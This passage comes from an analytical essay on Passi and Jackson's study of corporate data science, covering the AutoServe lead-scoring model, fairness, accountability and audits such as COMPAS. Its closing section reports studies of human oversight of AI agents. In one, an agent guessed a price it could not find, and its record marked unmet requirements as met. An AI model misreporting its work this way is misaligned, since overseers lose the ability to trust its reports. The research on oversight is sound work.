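Max blamed the data. Ray thought that the business team had perhaps expected "magic" and that the task itself was the problem. He said it might be possible to tell a borrower with a credit score of 750 from one with 450, but nearly all of AutoServe's applicants had poor credit, for "literally thousands of reasons" that the data couldn't capture. The data scientists at DeltaTribe had defended low scores with a similar argument. However, Ray was speaking after the project had failed, and the team had never had data on the dealers' decisions, which it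 had first wanted to predict.

The two accounts differ on how well the model performed. Passi and Barocas say its accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip, and they don't mention the 76%, the deleted leads or the refused pilot. Perhaps they are describing only the attempts that kept the borderline leads. Both figures could also describe the same model, since a model can have a precision of 76% and an overall accuracy of 51%, as the table shows.

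The disagreement affects how to interpret AutoServe's refusal. In the 2018 paper, AutoServe seems to reject a fairly good model because nobody could explain it. If the model was little better than chance, the staff were right to distrust it, and a better explanation might only have persuaded them to accept a bad model.

### How each version treats borrowers

Passi and Barocas also ask which version of the task was fairer. Suppose a borrower has a credit score of 480, and one dealer has often lent to similar people. AutoServe would send the lead to that dealer under matching, but might never send it to anyone under the 500 rule. Matching therefore gives more people a chance of a loan, although Passi and Barocas note that it could also exclude some if AutoServe set a minimum probability.

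But matching also learns from dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them. If a dealer has unfairly turned away a certain group of people, the model will learn to send such people elsewhere. The 500 rule doesn't use those decisions, so it might send a borrower with a score of 540 to a dealer who would otherwise never have seen them. Passi and Barocas conclude that matching looks better if the priority is to give each person as many chances to borrow as possible, and the 500 rule looks better if it is to reduce dealers' existing biases. They don't say which priority should come first.

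The case for the 500 rule seems weaker than this suggests. The cutoff came from beliefs about whom lenders already approved, so it partly repeats their past decisions. Dealers would also still make the final decision and could turn away the same people as before. But AutoServe didn't have enough data to do the matching well, so that option, which sounds fairer, may never have been available.

According to Passi and Barocas, the staff did not explicitly debate any of this, and data, cost and business needs shaped their choices far more than ethical views did. Neither paper reports what the borrowers thought.

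### Testing a task before committing to it

In *Tempo*, Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025) use this project as the first of four cases that show why teams need a quicker way to find out whether a prediction task will work. Their software, also called Tempo, lets data scientists and experts in a field define a task together. The data scientist writes short queries that set whom the model covers, when it makes predictions, what data it uses and what it predicts. Tempo then trains a rough model and lists subgroups in which, for example, the outcome is unusually common. It also warns the team if a few variables can provide nearly all of the model's predictive power.

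Sivaraman and colleagues tried Tempo with three teams. One team wanted to predict which patients receiving care at home would return to hospital within 30 days, using records from 7,537 people. Its first model had an AUROC of 58.5%, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient who returns above a random one who doesn't. Guessing would score 50%. Tempo showed that a few illnesses, such as heart failure and cancer, explained most of the predictions, and a pharmacy expert said such a model would surprise nobody. The team then tried only the 1,849 patients with kidney disease, but the AUROC fell to 51%. The team gave up on that version and began discussing other questions.

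In a second trial, with data on about 14,000 patients with sepsis, an analyst noticed that the model mainly predicted a drug treatment for people who had already received it. Doctors would have known about those patients anyway, so the analyst excluded them. In the third, a product manager at a web-browser start-up asked for a model to predict which tabs people would return to one to five hours later, because shorter-term predictions were less useful for the product.

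These trials show that experts can spot problems in a rough model, but not that Tempo leads to better models or saves time overall. Sivaraman and colleagues did most of the data cleaning and early modelling themselves and had no comparison group working without the software.

At AutoServe, a tool like this might have shown Ray and Max sooner that their records couldn't separate people with credit scores above 500 from those with scores below it. It would have helped less with matching, because the team had no data on the dealers' decisions. The data scientists had already told the business team to start collecting that data.

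## Who answers for a model, and to whom

No one seems to have checked the whole model in either project. At AutoServe, business analysts supplied the cutoff of 500, Max decided which leads to delete, and Martin was ready to describe how the team had tested the result. Passi and Jackson base their general argument on this division of labour. People with different expertise check different parts of a system, and they have to explain what they know to one another and take the rest on trust.

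### Stories and reputations

Data scientists test a model on data they kept out of its training, and business analysts ask the data scientists what they know about the business and what they have assumed. Passi and Jackson call this "focused skepticism", because a person who doubts one thing has to trust several others. An analyst who questions a surprising result, for instance, usually takes for granted that there were enough data. This may be why AutoServe's staff complained about the formulas and the score but, as far as the paper records, never asked which leads the score left out.

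People at DeepNetwork often explained things to one another with stories. Justin's talk of debts and bankruptcy made the high incomes look ordinary, and Max's comparison of a neural network to a child made an opaque model look ordinary too. Both stories were plausible, but only Justin's included a claim about borrowers that somebody could have checked.

People's trust in data and results sometimes depended on who had supplied them. Data scientists trusted a dataset more if it came from a business analyst than from a data engineer, and business teams trusted results from senior analysts and scientists. Passi and Jackson saw this only "at a few points" and don't say whether the trusted results were right. Relying on a colleague's record makes sense when there isn't time to check everything. But a business analyst who knows what a data field means may not know whether the software recorded it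 properly, and a data engineer is more likely to know that.

### Retracing a model or discussing it

Passi and Jackson use "algorithmic witnessing" for technical checks, in which data scientists retrace the steps behind a model, mostly by reproducing it and its results. Such a check can find a coding error, or a score that falls sharply on new data. It is less good at showing that a technically sound model answers the wrong question. A second data scientist who reran Max's code on the same data would presumably have got 76% again.

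Reviewers may also share the assumptions of the people they review. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) draws on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models in government and industry, including Pensim2, a British pensions model. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2 and used the same kind of simulation in its own work. That experience helped the office understand the model, but Kemper and Kolkman think the office was unlikely to question an approach it also relied on. They don't show that the review missed anything.

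In deliberative accountability, people with different expertise assess a system together, each by their own criteria. They can catch a mistaken belief about borrowers, as Martin and Justin did, or notice that a prediction is useless to the business. They can also miss problems that nobody thinks to ask about. Parth and Charles spent most of an hour on results and a list of features from which they couldn't tell whether a precision of 30% was better than guessing.

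AutoServe needed both kinds of check. A data scientist could have found the deletion in the code, but only someone who knew how AutoServe received its leads could see why it mattered.

Passi and Jackson cite *Water Models and Water Politics: Design, Deliberation, and Virtual Accountability* for the idea of deliberative accountability. Jackson presented that paper at a digital government conference in 2006, so the idea goes back to his research on models in public decisions. Passi and Jackson don't discuss how it changes inside a private company, which can choose who takes part in the deliberation.

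### Records, teaching and explanations

DeepNetwork put a lot of effort into documenting code but kept much poorer records of the choices its data scientists made when they cleaned data, selected models and built features. Passi and Jackson started keeping detailed records of projects and decisions while there, and they recommend that companies record these choices and their interim results. They add that poor records make it harder to comply with laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. At AutoServe, a useful entry would have recorded how many leads Max deleted, why, and how the score changed. Passi and Jackson don't say whether their records led anyone to change a decision.

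Someone also has to read the records. The British government published the details of its 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions, so that anyone could examine it. Its developers told Kolkman that very few people looked at the documentation, and they felt that the model's openness made people less likely to challenge its results. This was only the developers' impression, but it suggests that a company could gain trust by keeping records that nobody reads.

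Passi and Jackson also want data science courses to teach students to work with other departments and explain their results. Several people at the company said the data scientists they dealt with lacked the vocabulary for this. James, a senior member of a business team, described data scientists as "very eager to crunch numbers". The advice could apply to business staff too, since Parth might have been less disappointed if someone had taught him to compare a score with the base rate.

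Passi and Jackson advise anyone designing an explanation to ask who needs it and for what purpose. At DeltaTribe, for example, an employee phoning a customer and a manager deciding whether to use the model need different explanations.

### Trust in a poor model

Negotiation can lead people to trust a model that doesn't deserve it, and Passi and Jackson's own study provides some of the evidence. They saw staff break disappointing scores into their parts or put them in a more favourable context, which gave people reasons to accept weak models. Staff often took high scores at face value. Negotiation didn't always end in acceptance, as AutoServe's refusal shows, but Passi and Jackson don't show that it separated good models from bad ones.

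Passi and Jackson could reply that they are describing how people come to trust a model, not certifying that the trust is justified, just as a historian can explain why people believed Boyle without vouching for every experiment. This defends most of the paper well, but not its conclusion, where they say that calculation and negotiation together account for "the trustworthiness and effectiveness of data science". They report no pilot results showing that either model was effective.

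Passi and Sengers suggest a better defence in *Making data science systems work* (*Big Data & Society*, 2020). They also spent six months with a corporate data science team, and they describe how the people in one project negotiated what the system should do, how it should do it, and how to assess whether it worked. If what counts as "working" depends on such agreements, nobody can say whether a model deserves trust without knowing its purpose. Jasper and Parth, for instance, could have judged the same list of customers differently.

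This has limits, however. Once DeltaTribe had agreed to Jasper's aim of finding every customer about to cancel, further discussion could not change whether a list included them all.

### The people outside the company

Everyone who deliberated over these models worked for DeepNetwork or one of its subsidiaries. DeltaTribe's customers took no part, nor did AutoServe's dealers and borrowers. Passi and Jackson recognise early in the paper that the people most affected by a system may lack the knowledge to judge it, but their proposals are mainly about colleagues. AutoServe had a commercial reason to worry about dealers, who could stop buying leads, but less reason to worry about a borrower whom the model wrongly placed below 500 and who would probably never find out.

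In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They build on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defined accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum that can question, judge and possibly punish them. Cooper and colleagues argue that people harmed by faulty conduct, or their representatives, almost always belong in that forum. AutoServe's business team had some of a forum's powers, since it could question Max and refuse the pilot, but borrowers had none.

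The division of labour that lets more people check a model can also make it harder to say who is to blame. Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, called this the problem of "many hands" in 1996. Suppose AutoServe had used the model and a borrower with a good enough credit score got no offers. The analysts could blame Max's predictions, Max could blame the suppliers' data, and the suppliers could say they never intended their score ranges for this use. Cooper and colleagues add that developers can dismiss a harmful error as statistically unavoidable. If they promised 94% accuracy, they can say any particular mistake was among the 6% they expected.

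Kemper and Kolkman argue that opening a model to outsiders leads to accountability only if its audience is critical and well informed, and that few people have the skills to review a model. Even Pensim2's developers didn't understand all of it. Most borrowers couldn't have examined Max's neural network, though a regulator, journalist or consumer group might have done so for them.

Audits by outsiders often leave the main dispute unresolved. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) discusses four, including one of COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be charged with another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS wrongly classified Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The software's developer replied that this was the wrong measure, because defendants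 with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested, whatever their race.

Both sides can be right if the base rates differ, as an invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested later | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 150 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those not rearrested who were flagged | 200/500, or 40% | 100/750, or 13% |

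A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a defendant in group A who would not be rearrested is three times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. Rerunning the software can't settle which of these facts matters more. It also can't show whether the rearrests reflect crime or police habits, which was another part of the dispute.

In the other cases, people disagreed about what an audit should cover:

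- Pymetrics, which uses games to screen job applicants, gave auditors its source code and internal data. But the audit didn't examine whether the games were a reasonable way to choose employees, or whether the software disadvantaged groups such as Black women.
- ShotSpotter, which uses street microphones to detect gunfire, offered the American Civil Liberties Union its source code without any data. The organisation declined, partly because the code alone wouldn't settle the question. Another group then used police records and found that 86% of responses to the alerts ended without a reported crime. A report that ShotSpotter commissioned replied that a gun crime could still have taken place.
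- In Gender Shades, researchers found that three facial analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Two years later, a follow-up audit found no significant differences by skin colour or gender in those systems. Critics still objected to police using the technology, however accurate it was.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that an audit can settle a matter of fact when everyone concerned agrees on the standards and on how an institution should use the system. Without that agreement, they think an audit is more useful for opening a wider public argument. Their four cases all attracted a lot of public attention, so they don't show how often ordinary audits fail, but they do show that whoever decides what an audit covers can leave out the most important question. At DeepNetwork, the company's own staff made that decision.

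### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Software developers now also have to check the work of AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with other software. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work, and 12 worked at the researchers' own company.

The developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and planned tasks with it. They rarely watched it work and relied mostly on reviewing the finished code. To save time, many judged the code by the agent's plan, whether it passed tests, or a quick look. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

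The developers differed in how much of the code they took responsibility for. One approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another thought people should be "100% responsible" for the tests, and wouldn't need to look at the code if they could guarantee the tests were good. A third used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't think their own team had chosen the model behind it.

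Passi and Jackson at first disagreed about whether the developers' shortcuts were risky or just a way of coping, but eventually called them necessary adaptations. The interviews can't show how many errors got through, because nobody checked the code.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, measured errors in three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents. In the first study, they used an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the youth price because it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

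In the second study, participants judged answers the agent had already produced, which were shown with different summaries of its work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed too, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

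For the third study, the researchers built a new display that combined requirements and assumptions with the agent's detailed record. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 using the old display. But the share of answers they judged correctly rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The display may have encouraged this, because it showed a green tick whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain.

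Some of what Passi and Jackson saw at DeepNetwork also applies to these two studies, though neither is a follow-up to that research. Jasper wanted to know whether the data scientists' process made sense, and the people reviewing agents wanted to know much the same about the agents' process. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could show that a sensible-looking process can hide an error. In both settings, people also settled for results that seemed good enough. They used something easy to inspect, such as a feature list or a plan, to judge something they couldn't fully check.

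Other problems would have been hard to observe in 2017. Max could explain his neural network only in general terms, but he knew what he had done to the data, and his colleagues could ask him. An agent may write the code, the tests and the explanation, so all the reviewer's evidence can come from the system under review. Dhanorkar's participants were technical experts, yet they struggled to understand code they hadn't written. Each time they asked an agent to fix something, they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

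Agents may also undermine people's trust in one another. A business team that trusts a senior analyst's results assumes that the analyst has thought them through. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nobody Did This* that if an agent has reworked a colleague's contribution, the recipient can't tell whether the colleague could defend it, and the colleague may not know which ideas were their own. They doubt that better records can solve this. The paper is a workshop proposal and has no results. It describes an exercise in which groups use a report, its drafts and a log of every interaction with an agent to decide who should answer for the report if its main claim is wrong. The organisers wrote in advance that the log would contain no definitive answer.

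Passi and Jackson's argument suggests that the records they recommend could explain a decision only if someone made one. Max chose to delete the borderline leads and could have written down his reasons. If he had asked an agent to clean the data, a log might show that the leads were deleted, but perhaps nobody at AutoServe would have decided to delete them.
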